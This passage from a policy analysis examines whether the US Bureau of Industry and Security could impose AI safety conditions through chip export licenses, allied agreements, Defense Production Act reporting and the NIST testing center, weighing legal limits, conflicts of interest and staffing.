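| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | The White House and the Treasury Secretary | Trade bargaining |
| Looser firearms rules | The bureau, under a new administration | Industry influence |
| Easier drone exports | The President, by executive order | Industry influence |
| Slower routine licensing | Kessler and Lutnick, by most accounts | None of the three |
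| The November 2026 rule | The Treasury Department and the National Security Council | None of the three |

Moving the bureau to another department would do the most to address industry influence, because it would no longer answer to a secretary who also runs a program to sell AI chips. But exporters would still lobby it, and ECRA would still require it to consider their competitiveness. The decisions most consistent with industry influence were also about guns and drones, so a move might have changed little about AI.

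It would do almost nothing about trade bargaining. Congress gave the power over exports to the President, and any cabinet member the President can fire would have suspended the Affiliates Rule when told to. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the President directly, for example by requiring a waiting period before the government suspends a control. Such a law would also hinder trades worth making.

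Moving the bureau wouldn't remove the revenue interest either, because the 25 percent goes to the government rather than the bureau, whose officials gain nothing from it directly. If Nvidia recovered a tenth of the $100 billion market that Huang described, the government's share would be about $2.5 billion a year, more than ten times the bureau's 2026 budget. A move might make the arrangement slightly harder to repeat, because the bureau now handles both the licenses and the investigations behind Section 232 tariffs, but a president could still coordinate two departments.

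The government's interest in revenue may also grow. In December 2026 the President said publicly that he had considered having the government buy a stake in Nvidia. White House officials reportedly took the idea seriously, although he had not raised it with the company. As a shareholder, the government would profit from all of Nvidia's sales, including those to companies that had skipped a safety test. It would also bear part of the cost of any fine on Nvidia, whichever department imposed it.

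## Could the bureau hold allies to safety conditions?

The bureau could probably get some friendly governments to accept safety conditions, because they need American chips and have few other places to buy them. Getting honest test results from them would be much harder. A more basic obstacle with the closest allies is that a data center in Tokyo or Paris can normally buy advanced chips without a license, so the bureau has nothing to attach a condition to.

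### How American rules reach foreign buyers

Some Nvidia chips never enter the United States. For example, a factory in Taiwan makes a chip, another company builds it into a server, and the server goes straight to Kuala Lumpur. The bureau can still require a license, mainly through the foreign direct product rule.

For that rule to apply, the chip must be of a controlled kind, such as one fast enough to count as an advanced AI chip. It must also have a link to American technology. The link exists if the factory used certain American technology or software, or relied on machines that are themselves products of it, even if the chip contains no American parts. Finally, the sale must involve a destination or a buyer that the rule covers. For advanced AI chips the destination can be anywhere in the world, and Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau kept this worldwide reach when it repealed most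 of the AI Diffusion Rule. (The bureau decides separately which of those destinations need a license.)

An ally can't escape American controls just by designing its own chip, because the leading chip factories all use American tools. Bosch was fined under the same logic for sensors and software made in Germany. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) added more rules of this type in December 2024. Some apply to particular companies on the Entity List, which gained 140 names at the same time (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024).

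The November 2026 rule also covers what a data center does after it has the chips. If the data center starts renting a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies, whoever holds the chips needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. So the bureau already claims some authority over conduct after delivery, and a safety condition would need such authority.

The bureau cannot arrest a data-center manager in Malaysia, though. Its main power over a foreign buyer is to refuse the next shipment. That threat is serious for a company still expanding, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

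### Where the leverage ends

Buyers in most of the closest allied countries, including Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, still don't normally need a license, even after the November rule extended the requirement to five more countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Adding an ally would therefore be legally simple. But the five countries are on the list because of the risk of diversion. Adding Japan to make its companies test their models would be very hard to justify on that ground, and Tokyo would probably take it as an insult.

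Companies can also avoid the need for a license by renting computing power. The bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The November rule narrows that position for customers from China and other embargoed countries but does not abandon it. If a South Korean company trains a model on rented chips in Texas, no chip leaves the United States and nobody applies for a license.

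The leverage also weakens once a model is trained. A condition on the chips can bind the company that trained the model, but the company can copy the finished weights to servers in another country. The bureau removed its control on model weights in November, so it now has no specific license requirement for advanced weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Washington has tried three times in two years to set security terms for friendly countries that want AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt. It sorted the world into three groups:

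| Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union | No national limit |
| Most of the world, including Poland, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates | A national limit, with more for companies the bureau approved |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Almost none |

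The limit for each country in the middle group was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, at roughly 15,800 units each. Small orders did not count toward the limit.

Companies from the United States and the close partners could apply for approval to build beyond those limits, but they had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power within that group of countries. They could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the group, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. The bureau would have used outside assessors, company reports and its own visits to check whether approved companies followed its security guidelines.

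The rule also let a country double its limit by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, energy policy and technology security with Washington's, according to the White House's fact sheet. The White House hoped these agreements would spread shared values about how people develop and use AI. They were probably the best opening for safety terms in any American chip policy, because a government would have gained a higher limit by accepting them.

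In May 2025, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether allies would have kept the terms, but it does show how they felt about the ranking.

The European Commission said it was concerned and argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule had put 17 of the union's 27 members in the middle group, including Poland, a NATO ally, which was awkward for a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. American industry disliked the rule too. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), its chief executive was "deeply disappointed" and the group complained of "onerous licensing requirements". Morrison Foerster mentions protests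 from industry and allies as background to the decision not to enforce the rule, and the new administration had little reason to defend its predecessor's work against both.

### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration replaced national limits with individual deals. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, to guard against diversion, and to invest in data centers in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department said both would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements and the bureau would monitor them.

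The detailed requirements are confidential. In a Bloomberg article republished by Transport Topics, Nazak Nikakhtar said they were stricter than the Biden administration's national limits and that Kessler had "threaded the needle in such a beautiful way". Nikakhtar performed the duties of the bureau's under secretary in President Trump's first term, is a partner at the Washington firm Wiley, and has known Kessler for more than a decade. She may be right, but outsiders can't check her description against the text or tell whether G42 and Humain have kept to the terms.

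Secrecy has some advantages. A government may agree privately to an inspection that it could not defend in public, and the bureau can fit the terms to one company's buildings and customers. For security conditions, these advantages may justify the secrecy.

Secrecy would suit safety conditions badly. A Japanese official deciding whether to make Japanese companies test their models will want to know whether the United Arab Emirates agreed to the same test. An official who can't find out will naturally assume that the Emirates got easier terms in return for their investments. Researchers also could not examine a secret test for weaknesses, and the public in the buyer's country could not tell what its government had promised.

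### The November 2026 rule

The third attempt, the November 2026 rule, is public and in force. It requires licenses to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but lets sellers file a report instead if the buyer's parent company is American. A Google data center in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a license, while a Malaysian company has to wait for one.

The rule leaves most of the checking to businesses. Chip sellers and data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. The 12-million-unit threshold for serving Chinese companies equals roughly 760 H100s, so a data center must track how much it rents to each customer.

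Data centers also have to know what some customers are doing. The license requirement for serving Chinese companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use to suggest products. The same chips could train a chatbot, so a data center that relies on the exemption has to be able to tell the two uses apart. This is a modest precedent for safety conditions, which would also depend on how a company used its chips.

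The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened governments, writing that Commerce will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Commerce may also blacklist the companies involved. The threat makes the host government partly responsible for enforcing an American rule on its own territory. The rule is less than a month old, so it is too early to say whether the threat works.

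### How the affected governments responded

The Southeast Asian governments promised cooperation, some of them warmly. Singapore said it did not condone companies "using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws, and was going over the details with American officials. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China and would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) collects these statements.

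Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary after a request from the FBI, which was more convincing than issuing a statement. They found unused server racks with no AI chips in them, suggesting that the chips never arrived there.

Malaysia has the most at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects had stopped (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). That was on November 13, three days before the bureau filed the rule, so lenders were reacting to the prospect of new controls.

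Two days after the filing, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers to comply, but said Malaysia had seen no evidence of their tenants re-exporting chips illegally. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After the bureau blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia also raised the matter with its 117 approved data-center projects. Goh (2026), in *US AI chip blacklist*, reports that the government urged operators to cut ties with the seven companies, while The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that it ordered them to. An order would be much stronger, because an operator that ignores government advice has not necessarily broken Malaysian law.

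On December 1 Johari told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips, as CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also reports. "So, we proposed (to the US): give us a list," he said. Malaysia has its own customs service, so this may be partly an excuse, but customs records may show only that a company imported servers, not which chips were inside. Washington has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia is asking for the names it would need to stop it. If the bureau can't share a list of buyers with a government it expects to police them, it would hardly manage the exchange of test results and incident reports that safety conditions require.

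The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made in the country by American companies go only to the United States, but would not let Washington stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and producing chips for their own markets. "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

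Anwar's condition is odd because the November rule covers American chips coming into Malaysia, not chips that American companies make there and export. He may have been describing a separate trade negotiation, or he may have misunderstood the rule. Either way, he publicly announced what Malaysia would refuse before it was clear what Washington was asking for.

The new requirement did not apply to buyers in Japan, South Korea and the western European countries, so these countries' record on earlier controls is more informative. They have often accepted the substance of an American restriction but insisted on running it themselves. In 2023 Japan put its own controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, without naming China as the target. A year later the Dutch government took over export licensing for two older models of machine made by ASML, which had previously needed American licenses to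 export them.

In August 2025, the bureau withdrew the special status of Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese plants. The South Korean government could not overrule the decision, and its trade ministry said it would keep talking to Washington to limit the damage.

### Reasons to doubt the bureau's word

A government that builds a testing program around an American license wants to know that the United States will still care about the arrangement in three years. The bureau's record since 2025 is discouraging. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after four months and suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce with China. In the same year, it approved hundreds of thousands of AI chips for Chinese companies and told Malaysian companies to start applying for licenses.

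Each of those decisions can be defended separately. Together they give an ally a reason to wait before complying, because the rule may be gone before the first inspection. They also show that Washington will bargain over its controls with a country that can hurt the United States, which sends the wrong message to a country that has been cooperating.

The bureau may have had nobody to explain any of this. By April 2026 its International Policy Office, whose staff had also worked on the controls against Russia, was "completely vacant", according to several people cited by Transport Topics. Other officials can call foreign governments, and the State Department has embassies, but an embassy's generalists can't easily tell a foreign ministry why a threshold is 12 million units and not 20 million, or relay a technical objection to the person who wrote the rule. That person may not have worked at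 the bureau, since the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule.

Anwar said he had taken Malaysia's position to President Trump, Secretary of State Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. He did not mention anyone from Commerce. This is weak evidence, since prime ministers usually deal with presidents, but it is consistent with the bureau issuing licenses that allies discuss with other parts of the government.

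### Would allies comply?

The best reason to expect compliance is that buyers have little choice. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted its chip and electronics industries to advance, The Straits Times reported. Most AI companies still prefer Nvidia's chips, and the foreign direct product rule covers most possible substitutes. The Gulf companies accepted inspections and reporting to get the chips. Within two days of the filing, and before it understood the details, Malaysia told its data centers to follow the November rule.

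Allies are also used to American security terms, and some have helped write them. In September 2024 the bureau issued controls on quantum computers, chipmaking and other technologies on which it had reached "broad technical agreement" with its partners, according to its *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). Countries that adopted equivalent controls could trade the items with the United States without a license for each sale. This gave them a reason to join, and their own officials stayed in charge of their controls.

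Some allies want safer AI for their own reasons. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, includes safety duties for the largest models. A license condition that repeated local law would add very little to these developers' obligations.

However, the terms look commercial, because the November rule exempts companies with American parents. Washington can fine or prosecute those parents at home, but if the charges against Super Micro's co-founder are true, an American headquarters does not guarantee compliance. If the bureau copied the exemption into a safety condition, American companies, which make the strongest public models, could train and run them in Malaysia without a test, while a small Malaysian developer would have to pay for one. Any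 government would find that hard to defend to its own industry.

The bureau may also overrate how long the leverage will last. Every condition gives buyers another reason to try Huawei's chips. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion piece, describes Southeast Asian countries as already facing a choice between American and Chinese technology. The Chinese chips only have to be good enough for a company that mainly runs models and doesn't train the largest ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a data center that changes suppliers would have capable models to run.

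Some allies could also push back. Nvidia's chips need high-bandwidth memory, much of it from SK hynix in South Korea, and the factories that make the chips need ASML's machines from the Netherlands. Neither government is likely to cut off the United States over a testing requirement, but both can expect Washington to consider their objections in a way it would not consider Malaysia's.

How the buyer weighs all this probably depends less on the price of a test than on the wait. Suppose a company has borrowed $1 billion at 8 percent interest for a data center, and it can't open without its chips. A wait of 62 days, the bureau's average in fiscal 2025, costs it:

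$1 billion × 8% × 62 ÷ 365 ≈ $13.6 million

If testing a model costs $3 million, the delay costs more than four times as much. These figures are illustrative, and a large company could spend far more on testing, but Malaysia's frozen financing deals also suggest that delay is the larger burden. The bureau could set fairly demanding conditions if it answered on time, but slow and unpredictable answers will drive buyers away even if the conditions are mild.

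Countries like Malaysia would probably sign, at least for the next few years, because they need the chips now and the alternatives are still worse. Japan, South Korea and the large European countries would probably sign only an agreement they had helped to write. The bureau can't count on either group to give it accurate information about their models, because the threat to withhold chips works only if somebody discovers a breach.

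### What a safety condition would ask of an ally

The three precedents were all about keeping chips and computing power away from somebody else. An ally could accept them and carry on much as before with its own AI industry. A safety condition would ask for more:

| | Security condition | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| What the company reveals | Chip counts, customers, guards and networks | What its models can do, how it tested them and what has gone wrong |
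| Whom the terms restrict | Mostly outsiders, such as Chinese customers | The ally's own companies and researchers |
| What the host government accepts | American visits, and a say for Washington over who uses the chips | A say for Washington over which models the country's companies may train or release |
| How long the work lasts | As long as the chips are in use | As long as the company keeps changing its models |

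The disclosures would be the hardest part. If a test found that a French model could break into computer networks, reporting the result would alert the United States to a safety problem, but it would also reveal what France's best model could do to American networks. If the French defense ministry used the same model, the result might be a military secret. Companies would also object to sending details of their training methods to the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping their American competitors.

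Incident reports pose another problem, because a company would be reporting a serious accident to the agency that decides on its next shipment of chips. Unless the bureau promised not to punish honest reports, the company would be tempted to call the accident minor, and its government might quietly agree.

The bureau could ask for less by letting the ally do the testing. A national body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could run an agreed test and tell the bureau only whether the model had passed. This would follow the pattern of the 2024 controls, which gave easier access to partners with equivalent rules. The bureau would also need fewer testers and traveling inspectors of its own. But the United States would have to trust the ally not to be lenient with a favored domestic company, and many countries that buy the chips have no such institute yet.

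An ally that agreed to this would almost certainly want the same in return. It would ask who tests the American models its citizens use, and whether the bureau could stop the release of a model that failed.

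## Could the bureau hold American AI firms to safety conditions?

The bureau could not stop an American company from releasing a model that had failed a safety test, and it would almost certainly need a new law to gain that power. Most of its authority applies only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. It can, however, demand information from American developers, as it did in 2024. The government's main civilian model testers also work in the Commerce Department, but they cannot make a company cooperate.

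### What the bureau's powers cover at home

Suppose an American developer buys chips from an American seller, trains a model in Texas and sells access to customers in Ohio. None of these steps requires a license, because ECRA covers exports, resales from one foreign country to another and transfers within foreign countries, but not the ordinary use of a product in the United States. The bureau therefore has no license to which it could attach safety conditions.

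The bureau's powers reach the developer only at certain points:

| What the developer does | What the bureau can do | Use for a safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a very large model | Demand reports through an industry survey | It can ask about tests but not require them |
| Gives a foreign employee controlled technology | Require a license | Conditions could cover who gets access |
| Copies a model's weights to a server abroad | Regulate the export, though advanced weights no longer have an entry on the control list | Little, unless the bureau restores the entry |
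| Builds a data center abroad | License the chips in some countries | Some, but the November 2026 rule exempts most American-owned buyers in the countries it added |
| Helps a foreign weapons program | Forbid the help or require a license | Covers knowing support, not ordinary carelessness |

The bureau's power over foreign employees' access to technology affects American workplaces more than its other powers do. When a company in the United States gives a foreign national controlled technology or source code, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company needs a license if it would need one to send the same technology to that country, so it may need a license to share technology with one engineer but not with another.

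That would be a poor basis for a safety condition, because whether a company had to test its model would depend on the nationality of the people who built it. The company could also avoid the test by moving a few foreign employees to another project.

### The 2024 reporting proposal

The bureau came closest to supervising American developers through the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. The President can use it to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers under this law. On January 26, 2024, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most capable models.

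In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make the reporting regular. According to the text in the Federal Register, a company would have had to notify it of either of two activities:

- training a model with more than 10^26 computational operations
- acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between the machines

The second threshold is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the first threshold in:

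10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real clusters run well below full speed, so at 40 percent it would take about a month. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

Every quarter, a company would have told the bureau what it was doing and what it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions would have covered training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The bureau was particularly interested in whether a model could help people build biological weapons, find flaws in software or copy itself.

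The legal reasoning may matter more for safety conditions than the thresholds do. Accidents are hard to fit into ECRA's purposes. Under the Defense Production Act, the bureau argued that military suppliers would build AI models into their products, and that an unreliable model could cause accidents involving "injury or even loss of life". Its definition of the models covered included those that could evade human control through deception. The bureau had found a way to ask American companies about accidents and loss of control without calling either an export problem.

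But the proposal only let the bureau ask for information. It did not require a company to run a test, set a standard for passing one, or let the bureau delay a release. A company that had done no red-team testing would have had no results to report. The penalty was also weak. The Defense Production Act punishes a willful refusal to answer with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model, though the prison term would presumably matter to its executives.

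The workload would have been light. The bureau expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies reported, each would have spent about 330 hours, and the bureau would have received around 60 quarterly notices a year, compared with tens of thousands of license applications. A small team could have handled the notices if its members knew enough about AI to recognize an evasive answer. The bureau could have written the questions with the testers elsewhere in Commerce, but the proposal gave the testers no formal part in judging the replies.

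President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and the bureau does not appear to have finished the rule. A later president could order a similar survey without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps renewing that part of the Defense Production Act.

### Would the companies' secrets be safe?

The bureau acknowledged that the reports would contain "extremely sensitive" information. A foreign spy who read a red-team report on a model's hacking skills would know which model to steal, and an account of how the company guards the weights might help with the theft.

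In June 2025 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) gave developers good reason to worry about the bureau's security. The office's staff, posing as attackers already inside the bureau's networks, installed malicious software and removed thousands of made-up personal and business records. The bureau noticed nothing until the testers deliberately set off alerts. It then disabled one of their accounts but left them other ways in, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog*.

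The testers also guessed the passwords of 847 of 6,638 accounts, or 13 percent. The bureau could fix most of this problem quickly, because 814 of those accounts still had the default password from its help desk. Its failure to detect the intruders is harder to fix. The bureau accepted all 13 recommendations and had started on some before the report came out. Even so, a developer that received the bureau's questions in 2026 could reasonably ask for the results of a second test.

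### Relying on companies' own controls

When the bureau restricted the technology for advanced chips and for making them in October 2022, it left deemed exports out of the new license requirement. An American chip company could show the restricted technology to a Chinese engineer in California without a license, but needed one to send it to Shanghai. The engineer still could not lawfully pass the technology on to China.

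The bureau relied partly on companies to prevent this. In its *Management Alert* of October 4, 2023, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General warned that the bureau did not check whether the companies' internal controls worked, and asked it to consider a plan for reducing the risk. The bureau declined. Most of the public comments it had requested on the exclusion were supportive, but the auditors pointed out that it had not asked the public about such a plan.

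The auditors repeated the warning on September 23, 2024, in *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats*. This time the bureau agreed to act and said it would do more outreach to the companies concerned. It had to send the auditors an action plan within 60 days. It is unclear what the bureau has done since. The inspector general's June 2026 audit on China dealt instead with inspections of shipped goods.

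The bureau had reasonable grounds for the exclusion. Chinese engineers are valuable to American chip companies, and the companies have their own interest in monitoring who sees their designs. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy cleared the decision. The auditors did not object to the exclusion itself, but they faulted the bureau for not checking whether the companies deserved its trust once they no longer needed a license.

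In 2002 GAO recommended that Commerce monitor whether companies and universities followed the security conditions in the licenses that the bureau issued for their foreign employees. In 2011 GAO found that Commerce still had no program for doing so. A senior bureau official later said that the bureau had carried out the recommendation, but the inspector general did not verify this.

These conditions resembled a domestic safety condition more closely than anything in a chip license does, because they governed what an American organization did inside its own building and the bureau would not have needed a foreign government's permission to inspect. It still went at least nine years without a system for checking compliance. A developer's self-interest would also protect the public less well than a chip designer's protects its designs. The designer loses business to a competitor if a design leaks,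 while the developer may gain business by skipping a safety test and releasing its model first.

### The connected-vehicle rule

The bureau does regulate some products sold in the United States. Its connected-vehicle rule bans Chinese and Russian software from the systems that link new passenger cars to the outside world or drive them automatically. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the software ban starts with model year 2027 and a ban on connected hardware with model year 2030. Carmakers and importers must declare that their products comply, and can apply for permission to sell products the rule would otherwise forbid.

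Kessler said that several car companies had decided to remove foreign adversaries' technology after talking to the bureau. If so, manufacturers began changing their products in response to the rule before the bureau had punished anyone. They had clear instructions and years to prepare, and they risked losing a large market. A testing rule for AI models could be just as clear, but it probably couldn't give companies as much time to prepare, since developers may release several models in the time it takes to redesign a car.

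The bureau could not simply extend this rule to American AI companies, because the authority behind the rule concerns technology from foreign adversaries. That authority might support a ban on a Chinese model in American power stations, but not a requirement that an American developer test its own model. For cars, the government already separates screening foreign technology from testing safety. The bureau looks for Chinese software, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in another department, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards.

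The rule is also a poor test of whether Commerce would restrain the companies it promotes. American carmakers have to change suppliers, which costs them money, but the rule helps keep Chinese competitors out of their market. A requirement to test American models would give American developers no such benefit.

The office that runs the vehicle rule has lost about half its staff, according to Transport Topics. Kessler still asked for no increase in its budget for fiscal 2027, because he expected its workload to stay steady. The office may be able to fill its empty posts with its existing budget. But the staff left just before the first ban took effect, when the office had to read carmakers' declarations for the first time. Kessler said the office was "heavily focused" on getting the vehicle rule right and might later consider rules for other industries.

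### The testing center at NIST

The Commerce Department's AI testers work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards for industry. Their unit began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

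The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models for backdoors and works with industry on voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The page lists no power to require a test, fine a company or hold back a model.

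Congress gives the center about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. If a qualified tester costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that budget would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing. NIST (2026) planned to raise the budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a permanent basis in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page.

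CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

By then it was unclear whether Commerce still ran the center. Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage it with him. In October the White House planned to have three senior officials from the center report to them, and one White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's leaders had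 been asked to report to the White House informally.

The center had meanwhile stopped publishing most of its research. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, not the Commerce Secretary, to ask that the center resume publishing its evaluations (Senator Ted Budd's office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Some work has come out since. The center's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, and in October the data company Scale published a test of models' chemistry risks that it had developed with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

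The President's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register, gave Commerce only a supporting role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have such advanced hacking skills that the government should see them early. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to selected partners. Commerce is one of several departments that the agencies in charge consult. The order also states that nothing in that part of it authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

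The White House finished the details of this voluntary scheme in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September the President asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor that pact.

### Could the testers use the bureau's penalties?

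One obvious option is to combine the two Commerce units. The center has staff who can test models, and the bureau has agents who can investigate companies and impose fines. Both report to the same secretary, at least on paper, so they could start sharing staff and advice without waiting for Congress.

The law would limit how the bureau could use the center's findings. Suppose the center found that a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon. The bureau can fine a company for breaking an export rule, but releasing a dangerous model to American customers doesn't break one. The bureau could act on the finding only where it already had some legal power over the company, for example through a license for a data center abroad.

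Congress could close that gap by making a test compulsory and letting the bureau punish companies that skipped it. The two units would then have to divide the work, most simply by having the center write the test and judge the result while the bureau handled refusals, false reports and missed deadlines. The bureau's agents already investigate false statements on license applications. They would not need to understand how a model works to prove that a company had altered a test report, though they would need the center's staff as expert witnesses.

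The center might lose some cooperation from developers, who now show it their models knowing that it can't punish them. If it passed its findings to agents with arrest powers, the developers' lawyers would tell them to reveal as little as possible. A compulsory test would solve part of this problem, because companies would have to hand over their models. But the center also needs information that is hard to compel, such as an engineer's hunch about where a model is likely to fail. It could protect such disclosures by promising not to give the bureau anything a company volunteered, unless the company had lied.

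The center is also far too small to test every important American model, advise the bureau on foreign ones and testify in enforcement cases. Outside assessors could help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using research centers that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from the developers they would assess. The paper suggests this for the NSA's evaluations, because the agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The same objection would apply to a center that wrote a test, ran it and then supported a prosecution based on the result.

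### What the bills would change

The main Senate bill on the center in 2026 would leave most of these gaps. According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, the bill would create a center at NIST by law, set up a program of testing facilities with other agencies and extend NIST's authority to hire technical experts through 2035. This would make the center harder to abolish and easier to staff, but most of the activities would be voluntary, and a developer could still decline a test.

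A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would create a federal framework for governing AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California and New York already regulate the developers of the most advanced models. If Congress overrode those laws and left federal testing voluntary, American developers could have fewer binding duties than they do now.

A bill requiring tests would have to name a department to enforce them. If Congress chose Commerce, it could build on the center and borrow the bureau's agents, but the secretary responsible for selling American AI would also decide whether to punish an American AI company. If Congress chose the Energy Department, that secretary would have no export-promotion program to protect, but the department would have to take over the center or duplicate it, and hire its own investigators or arrange to use the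 bureau's. How the bill worded the companies' duty would matter as much as the choice of department, because an Energy program that companies could ignore would achieve less than a mandatory one at Commerce.

### Restraining the companies that Commerce promotes

Commerce has a more direct conflict of interest in regulating American developers than in regulating foreign chip buyers. A Malaysian cloud company buys from American industry, while the leading American developers make products that the department's AI export program exists to sell. If the bureau found one of their models unsafe, foreign buyers would have a reason to choose another.

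The bureau has fined large American companies such as Applied Materials and Cadence in cases it could present as protecting the country from China. It could not justify a fine that way if an American developer skipped a test before releasing a model to American customers.

American companies have done better when the government is deciding what to require. They got the exclusion for their foreign engineers in 2022 and the exemption for their overseas data centers in 2026. Commerce wasn't solely responsible for either, since other parts of the government cleared the exclusion and wrote the rule containing the exemption. The auditors traced the reasoning behind the exclusion to ECRA's language on technological leadership.

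The clearest conflict within Commerce is at the testing center. Its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In a March 2026 presentation, its chief of staff listed helping to spread American AI at home and abroad among its focus areas (NIST 2026). NIST justified the center's larger budget for 2027 partly by citing the "global adoption of American AI" and American dominance of the market. The center's testers have therefore been given the job of promoting American AI as well, whereas the bureau's staff are at least separate from the officials who promote exports.

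The two jobs are sometimes compatible. A Japanese bank may prefer an American model because a government laboratory has tested it. But the bank will trust the laboratory only if the laboratory also publishes bad results, and the center can currently withhold them.

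## Would a different agency do better?

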